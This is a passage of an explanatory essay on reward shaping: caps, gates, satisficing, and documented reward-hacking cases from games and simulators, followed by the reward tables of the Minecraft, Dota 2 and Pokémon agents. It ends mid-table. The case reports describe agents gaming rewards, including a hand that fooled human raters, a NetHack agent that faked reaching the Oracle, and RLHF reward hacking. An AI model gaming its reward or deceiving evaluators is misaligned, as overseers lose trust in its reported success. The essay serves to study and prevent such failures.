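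Gao and colleagues' Delta rule also relies on cancellation. It rewards each reasoning step with its score minus the next step's score, and leaves out the last step's score. A solution's intermediate rewards then add up to the score of its first step, which is at most 1 before weighting.

### Paying only after success

Gating makes the intermediate reward depend on the outcome. If *S* is 1 when the episode succeeds and 0 when it fails, and *P* is the prize for finishing, the episode pays

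$$S \times (P + f(x))$$

With a gate, an agent that circles forever earns nothing, however large *f* is. But an agent may still delay finishing to collect more reward. Suppose finishing earns 10 points plus 1 for each earlier lap of the 4-step loop, and the discount factor is 0.99. The best policy is to make 15 laps and then finish, which yields a discounted return about 37% higher than finishing immediately. A gate therefore needs a cap or a saturating curve as well.

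Gating brings back the sparse rewards that shaping was meant to fix. If an untrained agent completes the task in one episode in a million, it learns nothing from gathering wood in the other 999,999.

A milder gate rewards a quantity only when the agent puts it to its next use, for instance rewarding wood only once the agent has made it into planks. Suppose a task has five stages and an untrained agent gets through each with probability 1/10. It completes all five in one episode in 100,000 and the first two in one episode in 100, so it receives a reward for wood that depends on planks a thousand times as often as one that depends on final success. But the agent can now collect reward by making planks it doesn't need, so that stage needs its own limit.

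### Limits that are too high or too low

Even when each milestone's reward has a small cap, the rewards can add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and contains twelve milestones, each of which takes 15 steps and gives 10 points, only once. Finishing the task takes 60 steps and ends the episode. An agent that collects all twelve milestones earns 120 points but has too few steps left to finish. An agent that finishes has time for only nine milestones, which give 90 points. Without discounting, the reward for finishing must therefore exceed 30 points to make finishing worthwhile. If it is 25, the best policy collects all twelve milestones and never finishes.

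A designer can rule this out by making the prize larger than the capped terms' combined maximum, which is 120 here. A policy that never finishes then cannot outscore one that always does. Metoyer (2026) makes a similar check in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. The reward there for relieving simulated needs can total at most 0.75, and every layout sampled has a route that solves the task and earns more than that. The rule gives less protection early in training. An agent that succeeds in only one attempt in ten receives a tenth of the prize on average, so in the milestone example the prize would have to exceed 300 instead of 30. Very large prizes can also make learning harder, as the designers of the µRTS environment found.

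Caps can also be too low. In the sawmill example with a discount factor of 0.99, suppose all wood counts but only the first 20 logs earn reward. Gathering them by hand is worth 18.2, and building the mill first is worth 14.6, because the mill arrives too late to recover the time spent building it. The mill becomes the better choice only when the cap is above about 82 logs. A designer who lowers the cap to prevent hoarding may therefore remove the reason to automate. The saturating curve has the same weakness. If a house needs 60 logs and the alternative is worth 0.1, the agent stops at 32. Moving the stopping point to 60 while keeping the starting rate at 0.5 requires a *k* of about 37 and a maximum of about 18.6 points, which makes the wood reward larger relative to the prize.

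Beyond a hard cap the reward is flat, so an agent with 20 logs and an agent with 59 receive the same feedback, although one of them is much closer to a house. A curve that is flat at the start is worse, because the agent begins there. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared curves for training language models on human preferences. In their setting a reward model gives each complete answer a single score *r*, so a limit on one reward also limits the episode. Their preferred rule pays

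$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where *r*ref is the score of an answer from a reference model, usually the one that training starts from. The difference between the scores is therefore near zero at first, where the curve is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. They also tried a curve shifted to the right, whose slope at zero is only about 0.0004. It gave worse answers early in training and led to reward hacking later.

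Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded, rise quickly and then saturate. Their evidence is stronger for the bound than for the shape. In one experiment, capping the score at 5 reduced hacking. In a comparison on a small model, a judge preferred answers from the model trained with their curve to the starting model's answers 71% of the time, after adjusting for length. The figure was 67% when training rescaled each score between the lowest and highest seen so far, and 0.1% with the unmodified reward. But keeping scores within one standard deviation of the mean gave 0%. If that was a running mean, as in their related methods, the ceiling would have risen with the scores and set no lasting limit.

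Their curve rises everywhere, so it also leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged. But it reduces the model's gain from pursuing very high scores, and it keeps extreme rewards from destabilizing the network that predicts returns. The second effect seems important, because the benefit was smaller with a training method that has no such network.

### Weak incentives where other work goes unmeasured

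Economists have studied a similar problem in setting wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure only some of a worker's duties. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

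In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and bears a personal cost *C* that depends on both. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α per unit of measured performance. If measurement is exact and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The subscripts on *C* mark second derivatives, and the fraction is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit of effort on the measured one. If *B*₁ is 5, *B*₂ is 4 and the fraction is one half, the employer should pay 3 per unit, because each unit adds 5 in measured work but loses 2 in unmeasured work. If *B*₂ were 12, the best rate would be −1, and the employer would want to discourage the measured task. When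 the worker dislikes risk, noisy measurement lowers a positive rate further. If work on one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the best rate rises.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result for a home renovation. The contractor can spend time on finishing promptly, which the homeowner can measure, or on courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. Both kinds of work are equally tiring per hour, and the job is worthless if none of the unmeasured work is done. Any bonus for promptness, however small, then draws all the contractor's time to it, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

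By analogy, the reward for wood should be weaker when the unrewarded work is more valuable and competes more directly for the agent's time. But the fixed wage works only because the model assumes that people do some work without incentive pay. Without reward, a reinforcement learner starting from scratch keeps acting at random instead of doing useful work. The assumption fits better when earlier training has given the agent useful habits, which a weak reward may leave mostly intact.

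The model also assumes that pay is linear, and a cap behaves differently. Suppose the contractor would willingly work 40 hours and the bonus for promptness stops increasing after 10 hours of effort. The other 30 hours earn the same however they are used, so the contractor can spend them as the homeowner asks. In this model the cap is no better than a fixed wage, but it would be useful for an agent that wouldn't do the measured work at all without a reward.

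They also propose dividing the tasks, so that one worker does those that are easiest to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the rest. A designer could similarly train one agent to gather wood and another to build, so that a strong reward for wood can't draw the builder away from its task.

### Capped amounts and unlimited effort

A cap limits how much of something an agent has reason to obtain, but not how hard it will work to be sure of obtaining it. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with an AI told to paint one car pink. Its utility, the number whose expected value it maximises, is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance, so the AI may keep using resources to reduce the remaining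 doubt. If using more energy always raises the probability slightly, the best plan uses all the available energy.

The same calculation applies to an agent that earns 10 points for having 20 logs. Suppose it is 99% sure it has them, and that each time it recounts and adds any missing logs, it removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. The first recount is worth 0.09 points, the second 0.009 and the third 0.0009. If each one takes time that could earn 0.01 points elsewhere, the agent recounts once. If it could earn nothing elsewhere, another recount would always be worth making. As with the saturating curve, the agent stops because it has a better use for its time. A time limit or a small penalty per step can have the same effect.

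A cap discourages an agent from taking long shots. With a cap of 10, an agent already 99.99% sure of getting the full reward has no reason to switch to a drastic plan that works 99.9% of the time. Without a cap, it might accept even a small chance of an enormous reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also makes this case for capping, but adds that a cap can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. The cap limits the robot's reward for doing this, but the office can still get as dirty as before. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable rewards also applies to bounded rewards.

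Another response is to build an agent that doesn't maximise. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. In a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer is no safer than a maximiser if it can modify itself. A maximiser pursuing the same goal would achieve at least as high an expected utility, so becoming one may be an easy way for the satisficer to reach its threshold.

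One of the replies separates two ideas that the word "satisficer" tends to blur. If *x* is the number of paperclips an agent makes and the target is 9, the agent might care about

$$\min(E[x],\,9) \qquad \text{or} \qquad E[\min(x,\,9)]$$

where *E* is the expected value. Under the formula on the left, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips is good enough, since the expected number is 10. Under the formula on the right, that gamble is nearly worthless and nine certain paperclips are far better. A capped reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to the formula on the right. It produces a maximiser with bounded utility, so Armstrong's argument about satisficers doesn't apply to it, but the argument about the pink car does.

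Another commenter constructed a case in which a satisficer would have to rewrite itself into a maximiser. A contestant with a target of 9 paperclips tosses a coin on a game show. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which misses the target. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and her expected total would be 9, which meets it.

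Critics replied that she doesn't need to rewrite herself if she chooses a whole strategy before the toss instead of deciding move by move. Others objected that the example switches between definitions, since an agent whose utility stops rising at 9 has no reason to prefer 10. Armstrong eventually agreed with one critic that the dispute was largely about words. Satisficers as he defined them tend to become maximisers, and agents with bounded utility are already maximisers.

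A weaker form of his conclusion still holds. A threshold allows a modest plan but doesn't rule out an extreme one that also passes. Arbital adds that a satisficer will accept building another satisficer but may equally accept building a maximiser, so its restraint need not last. This matters for agents that can write software or delegate work, but has little bearing on a small game-playing policy that has no action for changing itself or building another agent.

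Two alternatives try to specify restraint more directly. Arbital describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they were without its intervention. No outcome can become more than 100 times as likely as before, which limits how far the agent can push towards any extreme. But if good outcomes were very unlikely to begin with, the agent will probably miss them. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that aim to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target, so that exceeding the target is also a failure. Because this goal fixes only the average, a coin toss between no logs and 40 meets a target of 20 as well as gathering exactly 20 does, so the designer would also have to limit the spread.

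## Case reports from games and simulators

The loops described so far are invented, but researchers have reported real ones since at least 1998. In several famous cases, an agent accumulated an intermediate quantity. In others, often described alongside them, an agent was rewarded for a success that never happened. Designers need to tell these apart because capping a reward can end a loop but can't fix a measurement that falsely registers success.

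### Loops that earned real progress points

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At one stage the agent was rewarded for progress towards the goal but not penalized for riding away from it, and it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the goal is 1,000 metres away, the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer, and it rides in a circle 40 metres across. Each lap is about 126 metres long. The bicycle gets 40 metres closer on one half of the lap and moves 40 metres away on the other half without penalty, so each lap earns 40 points. After 25 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres, the agent has earned as much as it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more. If it lost 1 point for each metre it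 moved away, a lap would earn nothing.

Mirchandani and colleagues cite this case as the reason they reward each simple instruction only once per episode. They describe the bicycle as circling the goal, which can't be quite right if the reward was for getting closer. A bicycle circling at a constant distance from the goal never gets closer to it, so the circle must have been off-centre or somewhere else.

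Their own method has a second safeguard. When the agent completes the whole task, they subtract the bonuses it has collected, scaled up to allow for discounting, from its final reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 earned 20 steps before the end leads to a deduction of about 0.61, which cancels the bonus after discounting. A successful episode is therefore worth the same whatever bonuses the agent picked up. An agent that fails keeps its bonuses, so they have to be small enough that failing with all of them is still worth less than succeeding.

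Murphy's example of a football player with a bonus for touching the ball also has a precedent. In their 1999 paper on potential-based shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell describe a report of a soccer-playing robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The designers had rewarded each contact, but they wanted the robot to have the ball and do something with it.

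The most famous case is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people would say that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other players. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

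That figure compares scores, not race results, and the post doesn't give the number of runs behind it. According to the post, the agent also scored higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way. The reward therefore favoured the lagoon, and more training or better exploration would not have sent the agent to the finish line.

The boat's only reward was points for targets, with no separate reward for finishing. The points were therefore not quite what DeepMind (2020) later called them, a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. A designer can remove a shaping reward that causes trouble and still have the task's own reward, but removing the points would have left the boat with nothing to learn from. OpenAI didn't report a fix, but suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human judgements of whole episodes, or training on many similar games so that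 the agent picks up a general idea of what racing games are for. It warned that training on many games could also go wrong, because an agent might learn from racing games that driving off the road matters little and apply that in a setting where it is serious.

A newer collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), contains 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their builders, 16 of them newly documented. One account, similar to the boat case, concerns the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units' hit points or shields. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields over time. The agents learned to hold off killing these units, let their shields recover and then damage them again.

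Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns 1 reward point. Killing it outright earns 150. Breaking the shield and letting it recover ten times before the kill earns another 500. The designers patched the exploit. In principle, they could have subtracted 1 reward point for each shield point restored, just as the bicycle could be penalized for metres lost.

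Agents could exploit this environment even without the intermediate reward. In some early runs without it, the researchers saw rewards rising and thought that their agents were learning to fight. The agents had in fact learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, at which point StarCraft's built-in game AI took over and fought the battle rather well. This time the reward was for the right thing and the problem was in the environment, so the designers changed what happened at the boundary.

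Dharna and colleagues also describe a milder kind of farming in NetHack, a game won by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bringing it back to the surface. An untrained agent essentially never wins, so researchers usually train on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents camped in the early levels and killed monsters there. The cause is less clear than in the boat's case, because camping looks the same whether the score favours it or the agent lacks the skill to do better. The deeper levels are more dangerous, and an agent that can't survive them may be right to stay where it is, even if the goal is to win eventually.

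### Readings that missed the intended quantity

In the next cases, the designer also tried to reward a step toward the goal, but the reward measured something else.

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up one toy brick and stack it on another. To encourage lifting, the researchers rewarded the height of the brick's underside. The arm learned to turn the brick over, which puts the underside on top. If the bricks are the same size, and ignoring their studs, the underside of an overturned brick on the table is as high as that of an upright brick stacked on another. The height of the brick's centre would have distinguished the two cases, since it is half a brick-height for the overturned brick and one and a half for the stacked one.

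Peter Whidden's agent for the role-playing game Pokémon Red shows that rewarding something only once depends on recognising when it recurs. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for each screen that looked different from every screen it had already seen, so each screen could earn reward only once. The agent soon learned to leave the starting room, but then it got stuck in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and people combined at random to produce screens that kept counting as new. The agent could earn reward more easily by watching them than by walking to the next town. Whidden raised how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

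Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that saw only which objects were present, rather than their exact pixels, would not have found endless novelty in the flowers, though it might then have found another source of it in the object information. A similar measurement failure let a Minecraft agent earn the reward for a crafting table without making one it could use.

Bird and Layzell (2002) used artificial evolution on real hardware to try to produce a circuit that would generate a steady wave at 25,000 cycles per second. Their score gave credit for producing any signal at all, for coming close to the right frequency and for holding it steady. The credit for any signal was meant to give evolution something to refine. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, although an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It was acting as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying waves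 from nearby computers. This was possible because the score rewarded amplification even if the output was noise, and measured steadiness over only two thousandths of a second, so some stray signals could pass as stable.

### Rewards for a success that never happened

Another NetHack case comes from Klissarov and colleagues (2024), who trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. They used a language model's judgements of what looks like progress to build a reward model, which encouraged the agent to explore. The environment recorded the agent as reaching the Oracle in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate.

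The researchers found that the agent spent its time on the first level hunting for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, and the monsters on the screen then change their appearance at every step. Often, one of them would eventually look like the Oracle. The success check tested only whether an Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success. *AI Finds A Way* describes this as feigning success, but the agent didn't need any notion of deceiving anyone, because eating the mold raised its return.

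The 40% came from a faulty detector of final success, not from a surplus of some intermediate quantity. But the exploration reward also played a part. Earlier algorithms trained in the same environment had not found the trick, and the researchers speculated that their agent found it because it explored more effectively. An intermediate reward that works well can thus lead an agent to a flaw elsewhere that weaker agents never reach.

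The detector can also be a person. In a 2017 experiment, people watched short clips of a simulated robot hand, filmed from a single camera, and chose the clip in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it had a grip. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

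The cases divide by whether the thing the designer meant to reward actually happened. In the table, a pay-once rule means each metre, target or other item can earn reward only once.

| Case | What earned reward | Did the intended event happen? | Would a pay-once rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Getting closer to the goal | Yes | Yes, if only a new closest approach counted |
| Soccer robot | Touching the ball | Yes | Yes, but play requires many touches |
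| Boat | Hitting targets | Yes | Yes, after one lap of the lagoon |
| StarCraft shields | Damaging enemies | Yes | Yes, if restored shield points earned nothing |
| NetHack camping | Mainly killing monsters | Yes | No, since each monster is a new one; it would take a cap on kills |
| Brick | Height of the underside | No, the arm had not lifted the brick | No |
| Pokémon flowers | Screens that looked new | No, the agent was in the same place | No, the rule was already in force |
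| NetHack Oracle | An Oracle's symbol beside the agent | No | No |
| Robot hand | A person's judgement of the grasp | No | No |

The first seven cases, from the bicycle to the flowers, involve an intermediate quantity, while the Oracle and the robot hand involve a faulty detector of success. In the brick and flower cases, the intermediate quantity was also badly measured.

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases differently, by whether the flaw was in the reward or in the environment, and they call the boundary fuzzy. By the distinction used here, only about five of their 26 anecdotes involve rewarding an intermediate quantity: the boat, the shields, the flowers, the Minecraft table and the radio. The rest include brilliant moves in Go, bugs in physics simulators, language models that fooled other language models, and scientific discoveries.

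### What case reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The boat agent outscored people at a racing game without finishing the race, which a designer might previously have assumed could not happen.

Case reports can also reveal the mechanism, most convincingly when someone tests it with a repair. Whidden changed one threshold and the agent left the flowers, which is good evidence that false novelty had kept it there. The boat's case has no such test, but the comparison of scores makes the explanation hard to doubt. Sometimes the mechanism remains unknown, as in one of the collection's robotics cases, where a program that was supposed to challenge two learning agents pushed harder against one of them. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished between them.

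Details also change as people retell a case. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training agents on games. The circle around the goal and the boat's supposed shaping reward are similar errors. None of these errors changes the lesson, but a designer choosing a remedy needs to know exactly what earned reward. Repetition can also make the evidence look larger than it is, because the boat is a single case that appears in one publication after another.

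To reduce such errors, Dharna and colleagues collected firsthand accounts where they could, listed the source of each anecdote and sometimes asked the researchers for further details. They posted a call to their networks and on social media, and approached people known to have a good story. The call asked for cases where AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe, and gave an example to show the expected "surprise factor". This is a sensible way to find instructive failures, but it can't show how common they are.

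The failure rate of intermediate rewards is unknown because nobody has counted how many designers have tried. Ten striking failures could come from twenty shaped rewards or from two thousand, a rate of 50% or 0.5%. Minor failures are probably missing from the published cases too. If an agent gathers a little more wood than it needs and wins slightly less often as a result, its designers may never notice, and they have little reason to report it if they do. The typical failure is therefore less spectacular than the published cases suggest, but those cases don't show whether failures in general are rarer or more common than they seem.

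Successes appear even less often in such collections. In its post on the boat, OpenAI says of imperfect but easily measured proxies that "often this works well". Randløv and Alstrøm's paper, which has "shaping" in its title, is remembered largely for a bicycle going in circles, but it reports that their agent learned both to balance and to ride to the goal.

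## Reward tables from Minecraft, Dota 2 and Pokémon

Case reports contain little about the rewards designers settle on when an agent works, but three projects have published their reward functions in full. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019. Another OpenAI agent made a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft in 2022, and in 2025 a much smaller agent played through the first few hours of Pokémon Red. The two OpenAI systems are old, but their designers faced the same problem as anyone who rewards an agent for intermediate steps. A reward table shows what its designers thought was necessary, but experiments are needed to test whether they were right, and the two largest projects ran very few on the reward itself.

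### Minecraft: working backwards from a diamond pickaxe

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. It had ten minutes in a new world to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than twenty. The agent acted 20 times a second, so an episode lasted 12,000 steps. Chopping a single log took 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent acting at random would essentially never get one. The researchers therefore trained the agent to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video before they used any reward.

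The Minecraft reward table was built backwards from the diamond pickaxe. It adds the three diamonds and two sticks needed to make one, then the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds, and so on. The agent is rewarded for each item only up to the number a person was estimated to gather. For example, the limit of 11 cobblestones covers eight for a furnace and three for a stone pickaxe.

| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Most it can pay |
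|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 of each | 1 | 1 each |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | No limit |

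Each item has a base reward set by its stage of the game: 1 for wood and stone, 2 for coal, 4 for iron and 8 for diamond. The designers divided this base by the maximum number of that item that earns a reward. Otherwise 20 planks would have earned 20 points and a crafting table 1, and they worried that the agent would concentrate on planks and neglect the table. After the division, 20 planks together earn as much as one table. Iron ore has a base of 4 and a limit of three blocks, so each block earns 4/3.

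The items with limits are worth up to 24 points in total. Three diamonds add 8 points, and the first diamond pickaxe adds another 8. The reward for the pickaxe is much smaller than the intermediate rewards combined, which was dangerous in the earlier example, where collecting twelve milestones left no time to finish. It matters less here because almost everything in the table is needed to make the pickaxe. The exceptions are the torches, some of the coal and three spare logs, which the designers included because they expected them to be useful. In practice, the agent rarely collected the spare logs, placed torches or burned coal.

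Baker and colleagues left diamonds and diamond pickaxes uncapped so that the agent would keep mining and crafting after its first success. Six diamonds and no pickaxe are therefore worth 16 points, the same as three diamonds and a pickaxe. Crafting is much quicker than finding three more diamonds, so making the pickaxe is still the faster way to earn those points. The best agent got an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For people given the same goal, the figures were 57%, 15% and 12%. Most people who found diamonds went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent usually didn't. It isn't clear from these percentages whether the agent found too few diamonds, ran out of time or couldn't do the crafting.

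The discount factor helps explain why the agent needed so many intermediate rewards. At 0.999 per step, its horizon is about a thousand steps, or 50 seconds. People often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and over that many steps discounting reduces the diamond's reward to about 0.0001 points. The large rewards at the end of the table therefore have almost no influence on the agent's early actions.

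An agent that pursues one nearby reward after another can also learn a bad strategy without farming anything. Once it has made a wooden pickaxe, its fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down. But this leaves the crafting table behind, and it needs a table to make its next tool. Picking the table up first takes only a few seconds. Baker and colleagues call the reward "deceptive" in such cases. A cap on cobblestone can't help, because the agent isn't collecting too much of it.

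"Video PreTraining" did not test the caps, the division by quantity or the rising base rewards separately. Training took about six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs, and each published result comes from a single run. Some preliminary runs gave every item the same total reward, and one of them showed signs of smelting iron. But those runs also used a different learning rate and a different penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour, so the effect of the rising rewards can't be isolated by comparing them with the later runs.

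When the penalty was removed, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which are worth at most 4 points in total. The researchers think it had learned skills for later items from the videos but lost them before it could get any reward for using them. An agent with no video training did worse still, because even a reward for every item on the route was too sparse for it to learn from without some initial skill. It never learned to collect logs reliably, though it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves.

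### The crafting table that wasn't there

Dharna and colleagues describe another incident from the same project. Minecraft has a recipe book that fills in the ingredients when a player selects an item. If the player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the ingredients appear, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it and the game doesn't record it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, so it had no real table for making a wooden pickaxe.

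The cap worked as intended by limiting the phantom table to 1 point per episode, but a cap doesn't prevent rewards for events that didn't happen. The cap may even have made recovery harder. If the phantom table used up the single reward, as the rule implies, a real table would then have earned nothing in itself, and the agent could have discovered its value only through the tools it made possible. Removing the cap would have been worse, because the agent could then have repeated the glitch for more reward.

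A better repair is to change what the reward counts. The designers could have rewarded the crafting event, which the glitch doesn't trigger, or some use of the table that a phantom can't imitate. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) does both, although it doesn't mention the glitch. Its agents have to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft, and they earn 3 points for crafting a table and another 3 for opening one, each only once per episode. They also earn 1 point each for up to four logs, 4 points each for up to three blocks of iron ore, and 30 points for the pickaxe. The twelve limits in this reward scheme add up to 140 points, so count caps of the 2022 kind are still in use.

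One version of the agent avoided the phantom table glitch. It had received extra training on videos of the first few minutes of play, in which people repeatedly make tables and simple tools. The researchers suspect it avoided the glitch because it already had a strong tendency to craft properly. Once an agent regularly makes real tables, using the glitch saves a few planks but gives up the tools and ores that follow, which are worth up to 36 points by the first diamond pickaxe.

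Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers believed phantom crafting was the main reason the agent without this extra training stalled. According to the original paper, however, that agent got as far as furnaces and iron ore, averaging about 13 points, and failed at smelting because it had almost never tried it. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, which requires a real crafting table, so a phantom table can't have stopped that agent. The glitch may have stalled other runs, or only some episodes.

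### Dota 2: corrections for counting twice and for playing late

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the rewards that trained OpenAI Five. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Heroes grow stronger by earning gold and experience, mainly from killing weak computer-controlled units called creeps. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's steps. The designers wanted the highest possible chance of winning, but they rewarded more than twenty things, including these:

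| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 to each hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 to each hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 |
| Landing the final blow on a creep (a "last hit") | −0.16 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |

The penalties for last hits and kills correct for double counting, even though both help a team win. A last hit already earns about 0.56 points through the gold and experience it brings. The designers thought this was too much, so they subtracted 0.16 to bring the total down to about 0.4, and they treated kills the same way. A designer who adds a bonus for an event should first work out what the event already earns through other terms.

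The hero keeps the reward for gold even after it spends or loses the gold, which avoids the hoarding problem from the log example. The hero also can't simply pick up gold it has spent.

Health follows a different rule. A hero with a fraction *x* of its full health has a health score of

$$\frac{x + 1 - (1-x)^4}{2}$$

and earns twice any change in the score. Going from 0 to 10% of full health is worth about 0.44 points, while going from 90% to 100% is worth only 0.10, so the agent has most reason to protect a hero that is nearly dead. Because the reward follows changes in both directions, a hero that is hurt and then heals gains nothing from the cycle. The designers set this curve once and never tuned it.

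**Subtracting the enemy's reward.** The designers subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero. If every hero in a match gains 1,000 gold, each earns 6 points and loses 6, so a truce in which both sides gather gold earns nothing. The agent played 80% of its training matches against its latest self, and without the subtraction two copies could both have scored well by avoiding each other. The subtraction also rewards obstructing the enemy. Keeping one opponent from gaining 100 gold earns each hero on the other team 0.12 points. But the subtraction doesn't reduce a hero's incentive to farm, since one more unit of gold still earns 0.006 points.

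**Weighting by time.** Heroes become so powerful late in a match that they can kill many creeps with one blow. Late play therefore produces far more reward, and the designers found that without a correction the agent would learn mostly from the end of the game. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{T/10}$$

where *T* is the number of minutes played. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and about 0.1 after 45. At the start of a match, a barracks would pay more than victory. By minute 45 it pays about 0.6 points and victory still pays 5. The weighting also works against farming, although that wasn't its stated purpose. A constant income of gold would earn less, over a match of any length, than 20 minutes at the starting rate. Real incomes rise during a match, so the actual limit is looser.

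Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but say that its guarantees "do not apply here". The gold reward alone would invalidate them, because it rises when a hero gains gold but doesn't fall when the hero spends or loses it. The team relied instead on their knowledge of the game and rewarded things that players generally agree are good. They chose the terms at the start of the project, made only minor changes later and report that the first choice worked fairly well.

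In a smaller experiment, the designers of the Dota 2 agent removed all the intermediate rewards, so that it learned only from wins and losses. They lengthened its horizon from three minutes to an hour so that early moves could be connected to the result. The agent reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0 and a simple scripted player scores about 100. The version that beat the world champions scored 254. The agent without intermediate rewards needed much more training to reach a given level, and it seemed weak in the opening but good at coordinating fights later.

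This surprised the researchers, who had called the extra signals important for successful training. The result suggests that intermediate rewards sped up learning but weren't necessary for competent play. The experiment was too small to show whether an agent could become a champion without them, and it didn't test any particular part of the reward design. The researchers ran a separate experiment on how far heroes should share their rewards with teammates, but they report none on the last-hit correction, the subtraction or the time weighting. OpenAI Five was a single training run that lasted ten months, so repeating it with one term changed was impractical.

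### Pokémon Red: four terms, three of them tested

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, a smaller project that allowed more experiments, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. The player leads up to six creatures called Pokémon, which fight, gain levels and recover their health at Pokémon Centers. To progress, the player must find the way between towns and beat strong opponents called gym leaders. An earlier agent by Peter Whidden, one of the researchers, had kept watching animated flowers because they earned it reward. The new agent earns its exploration reward for standing on a new map coordinate, so flowers and moving water no longer earn it anything.

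| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in a quest |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each map coordinate not yet visited in the episode |
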